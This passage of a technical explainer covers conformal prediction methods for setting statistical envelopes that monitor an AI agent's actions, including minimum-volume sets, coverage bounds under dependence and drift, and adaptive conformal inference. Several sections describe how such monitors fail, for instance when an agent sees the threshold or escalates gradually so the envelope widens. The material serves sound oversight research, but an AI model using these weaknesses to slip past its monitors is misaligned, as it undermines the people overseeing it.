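Here t is the density threshold of C*. The excess mass adds up the absolute difference between the density and t, divided by t, over all points in exactly one of the two sets.

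The same arithmetic works for the table of counts, where C* is the six-value set, the target is 92% and t = 10%. The interval from 1 to 9 has 85% coverage, so the first term is −0.07/0.10 = −0.7. The interval wrongly includes four values that are each 8 percentage points below the threshold, which adds 3.2, and wrongly omits the value 10, which is 5 points above it, adding 0.5. The total is 3.0, which is how many more values the interval contains than C*, despite its lower coverage.

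Ohn derives the fastest rates at which any method can reduce these errors as data accumulate. The theory concerns coverage for each individual input, which is impossible to achieve without assumptions, so Ohn assumes that the density changes smoothly with both the input and the outcome. Both rates depend on the number of input features, but only the rate for the excess mass also depends on the dimension of the outcome. With one input feature and a density that is smooth to second order, halving the coverage error takes about 6 times as many episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the excess mass takes about 3 times as many for a single count, but about 14,000 times as many for a trajectory of 50 counts.

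A single conformal threshold can't take full advantage of the faster rate for coverage, because it corrects errors in the density estimate only on average over inputs. In one of Ohn's examples, the true distribution has two peaks but the estimate has one, and a set that holds 90% of the probability under the estimate actually holds 98%. Ohn's alternative uses the density estimate only to rank outcomes. It then uses a second part of the data to measure how often outcomes for similar inputs fall within each candidate set, and a third part to set the final threshold. This achieves the best rate for coverage even if the density estimate is wrong, but the set may still have the wrong shape.

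If the density estimate is off by at most r everywhere, the volume wasted on shape is at most of order r², up to a logarithmic factor, so halving r cuts the bound to about a quarter. The guarantee is weaker if the estimate is accurate only on average, because it may be far off where the density crosses the threshold.

### Shapes in many dimensions

A maximum-over-steps band is a box with one side for each step, so its shape doesn't reflect how errors at different steps move together. For example, if the errors at two steps follow a bell curve with equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, the smallest 90% box has more than twice the area of the smallest 90% ellipse, which is long and thin. But the ellipse reaches 2.15 standard deviations from the forecast at each step, while the box reaches about 1.8. The box therefore gives an operator tighter limits for separate steps, but the ellipse is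 better at detecting unusual combinations, such as a high count at one step followed by a low one at the next.

In *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) fit the shape of the prediction set to the data. Their sets have the form ‖M(y − c)‖ ≤ 1, where c is the center and the matrix M determines the stretch and tilt. They can also learn the norm, which produces shapes ranging from pointed stars through diamonds and ellipsoids to near-boxes. On normally distributed data, their method selected a norm very close to the one that gives ellipsoids. Finding the smallest such set that contains a given share of the points is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), so they use approximations. They then rescale the result on held-out calibration data to restore the coverage guarantee.

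*Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such approximations can be from the optimum by comparing efficient algorithms with the smallest ball of slightly higher coverage. The table gives the guaranteed volume bounds in d dimensions.

| Method | Shape returned | Volume relative to the best ball |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient ball centered on a data point | Ball | 2^d |
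| Earlier algorithms based on small subsets of the data | Ball | about exp(d / log d) |
| New algorithm | Ellipsoid | about exp(√d) |
| New algorithm, if points in the best ball spread evenly in all directions | Ball | a constant |

Ignoring constants and lower-order terms, the first three factors are about 10¹⁵, 350,000 and 1,200 for a 50-step trajectory with one feature. These are worst cases, and real data may be much easier. If γ is the extra coverage of the ball used for comparison, the new algorithm also needs on the order of d²/γ² episodes, or about a million when d = 50 and γ = 0.05.

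The improvement depends on returning an ellipsoid rather than a ball. Gao and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that returns a ball can guarantee a volume within a factor of about exp(d^(1−ε)) of the best ball's, for any fixed ε above zero. In the hard cases, the points inside the best ball lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Cumulative counts probably resemble these cases more than the easy one, since the count at one step nearly determines the count at the next. The conformal version of the algorithm keeps its marginal coverage for any exchangeable data, so hard cases can make the envelope larger but can't reduce that coverage.

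### Why trajectories are hard

The dimension of a trajectory is the number of steps times the number of features, so an agent with 50 steps and two features has 100 dimensions. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) warns that estimating a density and then taking its level set becomes computationally difficult even in moderate dimensions. The amount of data needed is at least as serious a problem. For sets with reasonably smooth boundaries, Scott and Nowak give n^(−1/d) as the best rate at which the combined error in volume and coverage can fall, where n is the number of episodes and d is the dimension. Even with one feature, and so 50 dimensions, halving the error would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many episodes.

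The rate is better if only a few features affect the density. Scott and Nowak's method, which uses decision trees, has an error that depends on the number of these features, and the user doesn't need to know in advance which ones they are. A company can also reduce the number of features, for example by recording only the final count, the largest jump and the number of failed calls. The envelope is then much easier to learn, but it can't detect behavior that doesn't change any of those three numbers.

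Nearest-neighbor distances can rank points by density without an explicit density estimate. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (Root, Saligrama and Qian, 2018) ranks a new point by comparing the distance to its K-th nearest neighbor with the same distance for each point in the log. Points in dense regions have close neighbors, so the ranking approaches the true density ranking as data accumulate, provided the density is smooth. This limit guarantees little for 199 episodes in 50 dimensions, but the company can still use the distance as a nonconformity score and calibrate it on held-out episodes, which ensures coverage at any sample size.

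Volume also depends on how the company measures each feature. Changing from single records to dozens multiplies all volumes by the same constant and leaves the smallest set unchanged, but changing to a logarithmic scale can change which set is smallest. Suppose half of all episodes change 1 to 10 records and half change 100 to 200, evenly spread within each range. Measured in records, the smallest set with 50% coverage is the lower range. On a logarithmic scale, it lies almost entirely in the upper range, because that range spans a factor of 2 instead of 10. Methods that use balls or nearest neighbors are even more sensitive, because stretching a single feature can change their results.

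Sequences of tool calls have no natural volume, so the company has to choose a reference measure. One option is to count sequences. With 20 tools there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences of 50 calls, and any particular one is very rare. Long episodes would therefore be the first to fall outside the envelope, even if they are common as a group. Giving every length the same total weight would correct much of this bias.

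Hypothesis testing offers a better basis for choosing the reference measure. Scott and Nowak note that if the measure is a probability distribution, the minimum-volume set corresponds to the most powerful test for telling ordinary behavior from behavior drawn from that distribution. Among all envelopes with the same coverage, it is the one that behavior drawn from the reference distribution is most likely to fall outside. The company can therefore choose a distribution that represents what it wants to catch, such as random tool calls or recorded runs of a hijacked agent. It can then estimate an envelope's size by drawing runs from that distribution and measuring the share that fall inside. Using ordinary volume amounts to assuming that abnormal behavior is spread evenly over all possible values.

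### What to report besides average width

Researchers usually compare conformal methods by coverage and average width, but a method can reduce its average width by sometimes returning an empty interval. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doctors who predict recovery times for patients, 60% of whom recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor always predicts zero to four years. The other predicts zero to five years for three-quarters of patients, chosen at random, and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both have 60% coverage, but the second doctor's intervals average 3.75 years, compared with four for the first.

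In general, the trick returns an empty interval with probability 1−p and otherwise an interval with coverage (1−α)/p. It lowers the average width if the extra coverage widens the interval only slightly, and fails if, for example, the scores follow a bell curve. Min and colleagues tried it on ten regression datasets after adding a bias to the outcomes to imitate a badly specified model. Average width fell on nine, by up to 5%, and coverage practically didn't change. For the record-editing agent, the trick would mean flagging some episodes at random and watching the others less closely.

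To check for this, the researchers propose measuring interval stability, which is the variance of an interval's width over repeated runs with the same input and calibration data, averaged over inputs. It was zero for ordinary split conformal prediction and between 0.58 and 1.26 for the trick. But it also ranged from 0.01 to 1.41 for a legitimate method that retrains its scale estimate on each run, so a high value is only a reason to look closer. A value of zero doesn't rule out the problem either, because a rule that returned an empty envelope for every instruction with an even number of letters would also score zero. The company should also report how often its envelopes are empty or infinite, and how their widths are distributed.

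Comparing scores at a single coverage level can also be misleading. Clémençon and Thomas propose the mass-volume curve, which shows the volume of a score's envelope at every coverage level. One score is better than another if its curve is lower at some coverage levels and higher at none. The table gives points on the curves for the two scores in the example of corrections and merges.

| Values in the set | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
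|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, distance from the nearer of 2 and 9 | 42% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Coverage, distance from 5.5 | 4% | 28% | 70% | 100% |

Trajectory bands with the same volume can differ greatly. A two-step band with widths of 1 and 100 records has the same volume as one with widths of 10 and 10, but it would miss far more at the second step. An operator therefore also needs to know the widths at the steps that matter.

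*Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) also reports the number of convex pieces that make up the set. The two-piece set in the example is easy to read, but an envelope with hundreds of pieces would be hard to explain to an operator, and finding the most harmful trajectory it allows would take more computation.

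## Calibrating on dependent or slowly drifting records

A threshold computed once from past data may lose coverage if episodes affect one another or their distribution slowly changes, however well the company chooses the score and shape of its envelope. Researchers have derived upper bounds on the loss of coverage in both cases.

### Mixing and blocking

Suppose imports fail at random and six cleanup episodes follow each failure, as in the earlier example. Episodes more than six apart then share no failure, so they are independent. In most records, dependence fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed distance. A record is mixing if its parts become nearly independent as the gap between them grows.

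The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) measures how much dependence remains across a gap of τ episodes. It is the total variation distance between the true joint distribution of everything before and after the gap and the joint distribution if the two parts were independent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the import example, β(6) is zero.

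Blocking applies results for independent data to a mixing record. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) divides a record into interleaved subsamples, each containing every n-th step. If a subsample has m steps, replacing them with independent draws changes the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most m·β(n). Only the proof uses these subsamples, so the operator still calibrates on every step. But the guarantee is only about as strong as one for m independent steps.

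Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) showed in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* that ordinary split conformal prediction keeps approximate coverage on stationary β-mixing records, meaning those whose distribution does not change over time. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the loss of coverage is √(τ/n) + 2β(τ) for the best choice of τ. For the failed imports, with τ = 6 and n = 199 episodes, the first term is about 17 percentage points, which would be a serious loss.

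### Why ordinary split conformal often works

The actual loss of coverage is often much smaller. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated records in which each forecast error is the sum of the latest t+1 random shocks. The loss appeared to grow in proportion to t/n, without the square root. They then proved a bound of this form for the same method.

The proof compares the new episode with each old episode k by shortening the record in two ways. The first deletes the τ episodes just before the last k, leaving an early stretch followed by a stretch that ends with the new episode. The second deletes the τ episodes just after the first k and moves those first k to the end, so the record ends with episode k. The two stretches have the same lengths in both versions. If the record is stationary and stretches τ episodes apart are nearly independent, the two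 versions have nearly the same distribution, so the new episode is about as likely to have a high score as episode k.

The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the two versions. Deleting τ scores can move another score's rank by at most τ places, which costs at most τ/(n+1) in coverage. The total loss is therefore at most τ/(n+1) plus the average switch coefficient over all k, for whichever τ makes this sum smallest. For stationary records, this gives

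loss ≤ min over τ of { τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ) }

In the failed-imports example, τ = 6 and 199 calibration episodes limit the coverage loss to 6/200, or 3 percentage points, so a 90% envelope keeps at least 87% coverage. With 1,999 episodes, the loss is at most 0.3 points. If the company trained its forecaster on the episodes just before the calibration set, the forecaster and the first calibration scores are dependent too, which raises the bound on the loss for 199 episodes from 3.0 to 3.4 points.

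Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary records whose coverage loss is at least (1−α)/4 times the bound, or 22.5% of it for α = 0.1, but other records lose far less. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) evaluates the bound for a series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. With 2,000 observations, the bound is 3.3 points for ρ = 0.90, 6.2 for 0.95 and 23 for 0.99. These figures match the bound with β(τ) = ρ^τ, which gives 22.5 points for 200 observations at ρ = 0.90. But in the paper's simulations of an adaptive conformal method, coverage hardly fell as ρ rose.

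### Dependence without mixing

The bound is useless for some simple records. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) considers a series in which each value is half the previous value plus a coin flip, 0 or 1. The binary digits of the current value record every earlier flip, so the current value determines all earlier ones. The β-mixing and switch coefficients therefore equal 1 at every distance, even though the effect of each flip halves at every step. In simulations with this kind of dependence and 128 to 4,096 calibration points, coverage stayed within one percentage point of the 90% target.

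*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) replaces mixing with the functional dependence measure, which is how much later values change when an independent copy replaces one random shock, such as a coin flip. The paper uses this measure to prove that the coverage loss shrinks to zero for a closely related coin-flip series. But for this series and α = 0.1, the paper's most general bound applies only above about 39,000 calibration scores, where it still allows a loss of about 15 points. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the simulated losses were so small.

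Dependence makes the coverage of any one envelope less certain, even if average coverage barely changes. Suppose the episodes came in groups of seven, and the episodes in each group either all breached the envelope or all stayed inside. The 199 episodes would then count as only about 28 independent ones. Under the variance formula of Zhai and colleagues, the standard deviation of the envelope's true coverage would rise from 2.1 to about 5.6 points.

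The problem is worse in records with long memory, where correlations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. In one case the theory covers, the correlation between forecast errors falls by only 13% each time the distance between them doubles. Halving the spread of coverage then takes 32 times as many observations, compared with four times for independent data.

### One continuous record

An agent that never resets produces a single trajectory rather than separate episodes. Lee and Matni study this case for dynamical systems, whose next state depends on the current state and random noise. Their main example is a linear system in which the effect of each disturbance is multiplied by roughly ρ < 1 at each step. Its mixing coefficient at distance k is at most Γρ^k, where Γ is a constant. The system may start far from its long-run distribution, as long as it eventually settles there.

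Their guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the record, the breach rate in the long-run distribution exceeds α by no more than a margin that shrinks as the record grows. For ρ = 0.9, Γ = 1 and 100,000 steps, the proof uses subsamples of about 629 steps, spaced 159 steps apart, and the margin is 11.8 percentage points. Barber and Pananjady's bound for a stationary record with β(τ) = 0.9^τ is about 0.1 percentage points, but it applies to coverage averaged over possible records.

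Both figures are for single steps. To cover a longer stretch, the company can cut the record into consecutive windows of 50 steps and score each window by its largest scaled error, as if it were an episode. For a forecaster that uses the previous L windows, Barber and Pananjady's bound becomes (τ+L)/(n−L+1) + 2β(τ). If stretches 50 steps apart are practically independent (τ = 1) and each forecast uses only the window before it (L = 1), the loss with 199 windows, or 9,950 steps, is at most 2/199, about one percentage point.

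### Modeling recent errors

Other methods use the order of past errors to improve the forecast or the width of the band. *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020) introduces EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which needs no separate calibration set. EnbPI trains many forecasters on random resamples of the record. It scores each past point by combining only the forecasters that did not train on it. Quantiles of the resulting errors set the interval, and new errors replace the oldest ones as outcomes arrive.

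For dependent data, EnbPI's coverage guarantee is only asymptotic, so coverage approaches the target as the record grows but isn't guaranteed exactly at any fixed size. According to *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), this guarantee requires stationary errors, a form of mixing weaker than β-mixing, and a forecaster that converges to the correct predictions. By contrast, Oliveira and colleagues' bound for split conformal prediction holds for any forecaster. A modified version of EnbPI guarantees 1−2α coverage in finite samples, or 80% for α = 0.1, but only for exchangeable data.

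EnbPI also gives every input the same width at a given time, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes as a major limitation. A band of ordinary width is probably too narrow for the cleanup after a failed import. SPCI, from *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), instead predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors, so it can widen the band during the cleanup. Its guarantee is also asymptotic and depends on how well it learns those quantiles. A wider band may hide a second, unrelated problem during the cleanup.

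Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, estimate the next error's quantiles by giving more weight to past errors that followed a sequence similar to the recent one. They prove asymptotic coverage conditional on the recent errors. They also give a finite-sample bound on marginal coverage, but it compares their weights with ideal weights that an operator can't calculate, because those depend on the true probability of every possible ordering of the errors.

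Reusing training data for calibration is risky when neighboring points are alike, because a forecaster trained on a point's neighbors may predict that point too well. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) therefore scores each point with a forecaster trained on everything except that point and a window of points just after it, which would not exist yet in real use.

### Giving recent episodes more weight

A mixing record can still have a stable distribution, but under drift the oldest episodes may no longer resemble new ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let them count for less. The company gives each old episode a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data. The new episode gets weight 1, and dividing by the total gives normalized weights:

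w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

The threshold is the smallest q for which old episodes with scores of at most q have a total normalized weight of at least 1−α. The new score is unknown, so the rule treats it as infinite. If all weights equal 1, this is the usual split conformal rule.

To bound the loss, let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the sequence of scores in its real order and the same sequence with the new score and the i-th score swapped. Then

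loss ≤ w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ

The proof extends the rank argument for exchangeable episodes. For α = 0.1, a score counts as high if it lies above the weighted 90% quantile of all n+1 scores. High scores hold at most 10% of the total weight. If the new episode breaches its envelope, its score is still high after being swapped with the i-th one, because no old episode has more weight than the new one. Undoing the swap changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ, so the breach probability is at most the probability that the i-th score is high in the real order, plus dᵢ. Averaging over all positions with the normalized weights bounds the breach probability by 10% plus the sum in the bound.

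If the episodes are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so fixed weights cause no loss of coverage. If they are independent but their distribution drifts, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th episode and the new one. The factor of two appears because a swap changes two positions.

### How quickly to discount old episodes

Suppose that episodes are independent and that their distribution changes by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one episode to the next. The company weights each episode by 0.99 to the power of its age, where the latest episode has age 1. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. To guarantee 90% coverage, the company can aim for 92%.

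With equal weights, the bound is 0.0001 times the number of episodes. For 199 episodes, it is about 2.0 percentage points, and weighting lowers it only to 1.4. For 2,000 episodes, weighting lowers it from 20 points to 2. The table shows how the choice of base affects a long log with this rate of drift.

| Weight | Total weight | Maximum loss, points | Smallest usable α | Equally weighted episodes with the same noise |
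|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^age | 10 | 0.2 | just over 10% | 19 |
| 0.95^age | 20 | 0.4 | about 5% | 39 |
| 0.99^age | 100 | 2 | about 1% | 199 |
| 0.999^age | 1,000 | 20 | about 0.1% | 1,999 |

The total weight, including the new episode's, is one measure of the effective sample size. It determines the smallest usable α because the new episode's share of the weight must not exceed α. With weights of 0.9^age, the total is below 10 for any finite log, so the new episode, which has weight 1, always has a share above 0.1. The threshold at α = 0.1 is therefore infinite however long the log is.

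The last column uses a different measure, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Barber and colleagues use it to set weights in a study of election data. It describes how much the threshold varies by chance. With weights of 0.99^age, true coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 points, similar to the maximum loss from drift. Slower discounting would reduce this variation but increase the possible loss from drift.

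Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give a reason for using powers of a constant as weights. They minimize the bound on the loss while rewarding entropy, which is higher when the weight is spread over many episodes. If an episode's possible difference from the new one grows linearly with its age, the resulting weight is a constant raised to the power of that age. They also extend the bound from breaches to other losses that never increase as the prediction set grows. The company could use this to limit the average share of steps outside the envelope.

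Barber and colleagues tested weights of 0.99^age with linear regression and a 90% coverage target. Each simulation had 2,000 data points. The real data were electricity transfers between two Australian states. The table gives average coverage, with average interval width in parentheses. Widths are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Equal weights | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and regression |
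|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Two abrupt changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the regression as well made the intervals narrower, because the forecasts followed changes in the data. All three methods had 90% to 91% coverage when the electricity data were shuffled into random order, so the original loss came from the order of the data.

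### Limits of the drift bound

The swap bound holds for any data, but the company can't work out its size from the log alone, because each episode is a single draw from the distribution at that moment. Over 100 episodes, a drift of 0.0001 per episode could change the probability of an event by one point, but if the company compared two groups of 100 episodes, the difference in how often a 10% event occurred would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points from chance alone. The figure of 0.0001 must come from knowledge of why behavior changes, such as how quickly staff or tasks turn over. If the true drift were 0.001, the maximum loss with 0.99^age would be 20 points instead of 2.

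The bound may also be far above the actual loss of coverage. Total variation distance counts every change in the distribution of scores, including changes that don't move any score across the threshold. Drift can also raise coverage, for example if the agent becomes more predictable and prediction errors shrink, and the envelope is then wider than necessary.

An abrupt change can make the bound vacuous. Suppose the company replaces the agent's model and its behavior changes completely. If episodes are independent, the maximum loss of coverage k episodes later is 0.99^k. After 10 episodes that is 90 points, so a 90% envelope has practically no guaranteed coverage. The maximum loss falls to 37 points after 100 episodes and 5 after 300.

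If the company knows when the change happened, it can give all earlier episodes zero weight and then needs only the usual minimum of nine new episodes at α = 0.1. If it infers the date from the scores, the weights are not fixed in advance, and the bound must use distances conditional on the chosen weights. Online methods avoid choosing a date by adjusting the threshold after every outcome, but they target long-run coverage.

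The swap bound can also be large for a stationary record if neighboring points are strongly dependent. In a smooth series, swapping today's value with one from last month creates two visible jumps. Switch coefficients avoid this problem by moving whole stretches of data, but bounding them through β-mixing requires a stationary record.

Lee and Matni give a weighted result for records that are both dependent and drifting. It adds two terms to α, one for sampling noise and one for the difference between the current breach probability and the weighted average of past ones. The second term is unknown without further assumptions. With weights of 0.99^age and 95% confidence, the sampling-noise term alone is 35 percentage points.

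## Adjusting the envelope after every outcome

Fixed weights protect against drift only if the company knows roughly how fast behavior changes. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, doesn't require this knowledge. It widens the envelope after every breach and narrows it a little after every covered episode. This guarantees coverage over the long run, but not at each step. As *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out, a method that makes no assumptions about how the future resembles the past can guarantee the right coverage at the next step only by including every outcome in its set.

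### The update and its proof

The company still sets its threshold from ranked past scores, but the level now changes from episode to episode. Let αₜ be the level for episode t, so that a share 1−αₜ of the logged scores lie at or below the threshold. Let errₜ be 1 if the episode breaches its envelope and 0 if it doesn't. The next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A breach then lowers the level by 0.0045 and a covered episode raises it by 0.0005, so one breach cancels nine covered episodes. If αₜ falls below 0, the envelope contains every trajectory. If αₜ rises above 1, the envelope is empty.

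These two extremes keep the level within limits. Below 0, a breach is impossible, so the level must rise. Above 1, a breach is certain, so the level must fall. A single update changes the level by less than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T episodes gives

number of breaches − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / γ

because all the levels in between cancel. Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1+γ, it follows that

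|breach rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The breach rate is therefore within about 36 percentage points of the target after 500 outcomes and within about 1.8 points after 10,000.

The formula gives a looser bound than necessary for an operator who mainly fears too many breaches. The number of breaches can fall short of the target by up to 181 but exceed it by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21. The breach rate is therefore at most 14.2% after 500 outcomes and 10.2% after 10,000.

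For the record-editing agent, one outcome is a whole episode. A company that runs ten episodes a day has 500 outcomes after 50 days and 10,000 after nearly three years. Updating after every step would produce 10,000 outcomes in 200 episodes of 50 steps, but the guarantee would apply to steps rather than to whole episodes, so every episode could still breach its envelope.

### Tests on stock prices and election results

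Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on the daily volatility of stock prices, with a 90% coverage target. They fitted a standard volatility model to the latest 1,250 trading days and scored each forecast by its relative error. They examined 12 stocks and highlight four for which a fixed level clearly failed. Averaged over two-year windows, coverage at the fixed level moved far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI kept coverage within the range expected if breaches were independent and each had a 10% probability. It also performed well on the other eight stocks.

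ACI's coverage still depended on the choice of score. It swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used absolute instead of relative errors, because the typical size of an absolute error changes with the state of the market. A larger step size only partly reduced these swings.

The second test used Joe Biden's 2020 vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, arranged from east to west to imitate the order in which results arrive on election night. With a fixed level, coverage dropped whenever the results moved into a new time zone, while ACI kept coverage near 90% throughout.

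### Agents that react to the threshold

The proof of the long-run bound doesn't use probability. It assumes only that nothing can breach an infinite envelope, that everything breaches an empty one, and that the company learns every outcome. The bound would still hold if the agent saw the threshold before each episode and chose its actions accordingly. This is a major advantage over split conformal prediction, whose guarantee fails if the agent or its users respond to the envelope. For example, if employees start splitting large merges into small ones, ACI narrows the envelope until about one episode in ten breaches it again.

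But the same property makes the breach rate a poor warning sign, because it returns to about 10% whether the agent's behavior improves or deteriorates. If an agent gradually goes from changing 50 records per episode to changing 500, the envelope widens too. The company should therefore also monitor the threshold and set a fixed limit on the behavior it will accept.

### Coverage without information

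Envelopes can meet the long-run bound without being useful. A sequence that repeats nine envelopes that contain everything followed by one that is empty also meets the target, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a sequence as a baseline in its experiments. Judged by long-run coverage alone, this sequence is better than ACI, because its number of breaches is always within 0.9 of the target, compared with 181 in ACI's bound.

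*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) proposes a second criterion, regret, to rule out such sequences. Regret is a method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. For a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the threshold is below the score and 0.1 for each unit it is above. Suppose every score is 50 records and the largest possible score is 100. A fixed threshold of 50 has no loss. The trivial sequence loses 5 in each of the nine episodes with a threshold of 100 and 45 in the tenth, where the threshold is 0, for an average of 9 per episode. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while a good method's regret grows more slowly.

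However, low regret does not guarantee coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that such regret measures often don't correspond directly to the coverage of the current prediction set.

### Infinite envelopes and runs of breaches

ACI itself can produce the trivial pattern. Suppose the company replaces the agent's model but keeps using the old log, and every new score is higher than all 199 scores in that log. After 23 breaches in a row, the level has dropped from 0.1 to below 0, and the envelope becomes infinite. Once the level rises back to 0, the envelope is finite again and the next episode breaches it. From then on, nine infinite envelopes follow every breach.

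Replacing the oldest scores with new ones prevents this. The threshold then lies among the new scores after 11 breaches, compared with 20 at a fixed level of 10%.

A larger step size makes the envelope react faster but produces infinite envelopes more often. With γ = 0.1, two consecutive breaches lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next eight envelopes are infinite. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) observed this in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* when forecasting Amazon's daily share price. With γ = 0.1, ACI's coverage stayed very close to 90%, but only because many of its sets were infinite.

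Their remedy is quantile tracking, which applies the same update directly to the threshold:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α)

With η = 10 records, a breach widens the envelope by 9 records on each side and a covered episode narrows it by 1. The envelope never becomes infinite. If scores lie between 0 and B and the threshold starts in that range, the breach rate after T episodes differs from the target by at most (B+η)/(ηT). The company doesn't need to know B to run the method, but the guarantee is weak if B is large compared with η. If an episode could be off by as many as 10,000 records, the bound for η = 10 is 1,001/T, or about 10 percentage points after 10,000 episodes. The researchers suggest setting η to about a tenth of the largest recent score.

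Neither method prevents breaches from clustering. After a long quiet period, ACI's level may have risen to 0.5. If the agent then starts to breach every finite envelope and the log stays the same, the envelope becomes infinite only after 112 breaches in a row. The proof allows up to 224. Such a run could last for weeks and barely change an average over 10,000 episodes.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) therefore also report the worst local coverage error, which is the largest gap between the breach rate and the target in any window of a given length, such as 100 or 250 outcomes. A company can calculate this error from its own log.

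### Choosing the step size

Gibbs and Candès also prove a bound on how far the breach probability at a single time is from its target. They assume that a hidden state, such as the condition of a market, determines the distribution of outcomes, that the log and the scoring rule stay fixed, and that ACI has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern. Let α*ₜ be the level that would give exactly the right coverage at time t. The bound is smallest when γ = √(2D), where D is the average change in α*ₜ from one outcome to the next. A step size of 0.005 therefore minimizes the bound if the ideal level moves by about 0.00125 percentage points per outcome. If the drift is 100 times faster, the step size that minimizes the bound is 0.05.

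The company doesn't know D, and the speed of drift may itself change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) addresses this by running eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, the method (DtACI) gives more weight to the copies with the lowest recent loss, using the same kind of loss as in the definition of regret. It uses the weighted average of the copies' levels. It also spreads a small share of the weight equally across all copies, so that one that performed badly in the past can quickly regain influence.

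In simulations where the speed of drift changed abruptly, DtACI followed the ideal level better than two alternatives, which give more weight to the distant past. It did slightly worse when nothing changed, because its step size never reaches zero. The theory bounds DtACI's average loss over any stretch of a chosen length, such as 500 outcomes, based on how much drift occurs in it. The drawback is that long-run coverage may be slightly off target unless the tuning of the weights slows down over time. Gibbs and Candès found this bias too small to matter in their examples.

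Gibbs and Candès also discuss Bastani and colleagues' criticism that ACI may reach its target by alternating between envelopes that are too wide and too narrow. Bastani and colleagues' own method aims for correct coverage within each group of outcomes for which it used the same level. This excludes the trivial sequence, whose infinite envelopes have 100% coverage and whose empty ones have 0%. But in Gibbs and Candès's simulations, the method adapted poorly to drift.

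### Anticipating trends

ACI reacts to breaches only after they occur, even when the company could have predicted them, as with the bulk merges at the end of the financial year. Conformal PID control, the main method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, adds a forecast of the next threshold and a correction for the accumulated gap between actual and expected breaches. It is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to keep machines at a set point.

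The forecast can be arbitrarily bad without affecting long-run coverage. The correction grows with the accumulated gap, and once the gap passes a certain limit, the threshold exceeds every possible score. The next outcome is then certain to be covered, which reduces the gap. If the gap passes the limit in the other direction, the next outcome is certain to be missed, which also reduces the gap. Long-run coverage therefore reaches its target as long as the limit grows more slowly than the number of outcomes.

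The researchers tested the method on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, using ranges meant to contain the actual number 80% of the time. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official US forecast's range missed the actual number in eight of ten weeks. Conformal PID control missed it in three, because it forecast the threshold using errors from other states that the wave had also reached. This advantage depends on the errors having a predictable pattern. For Amazon's share price, forecasting the threshold sometimes made coverage and width more erratic.

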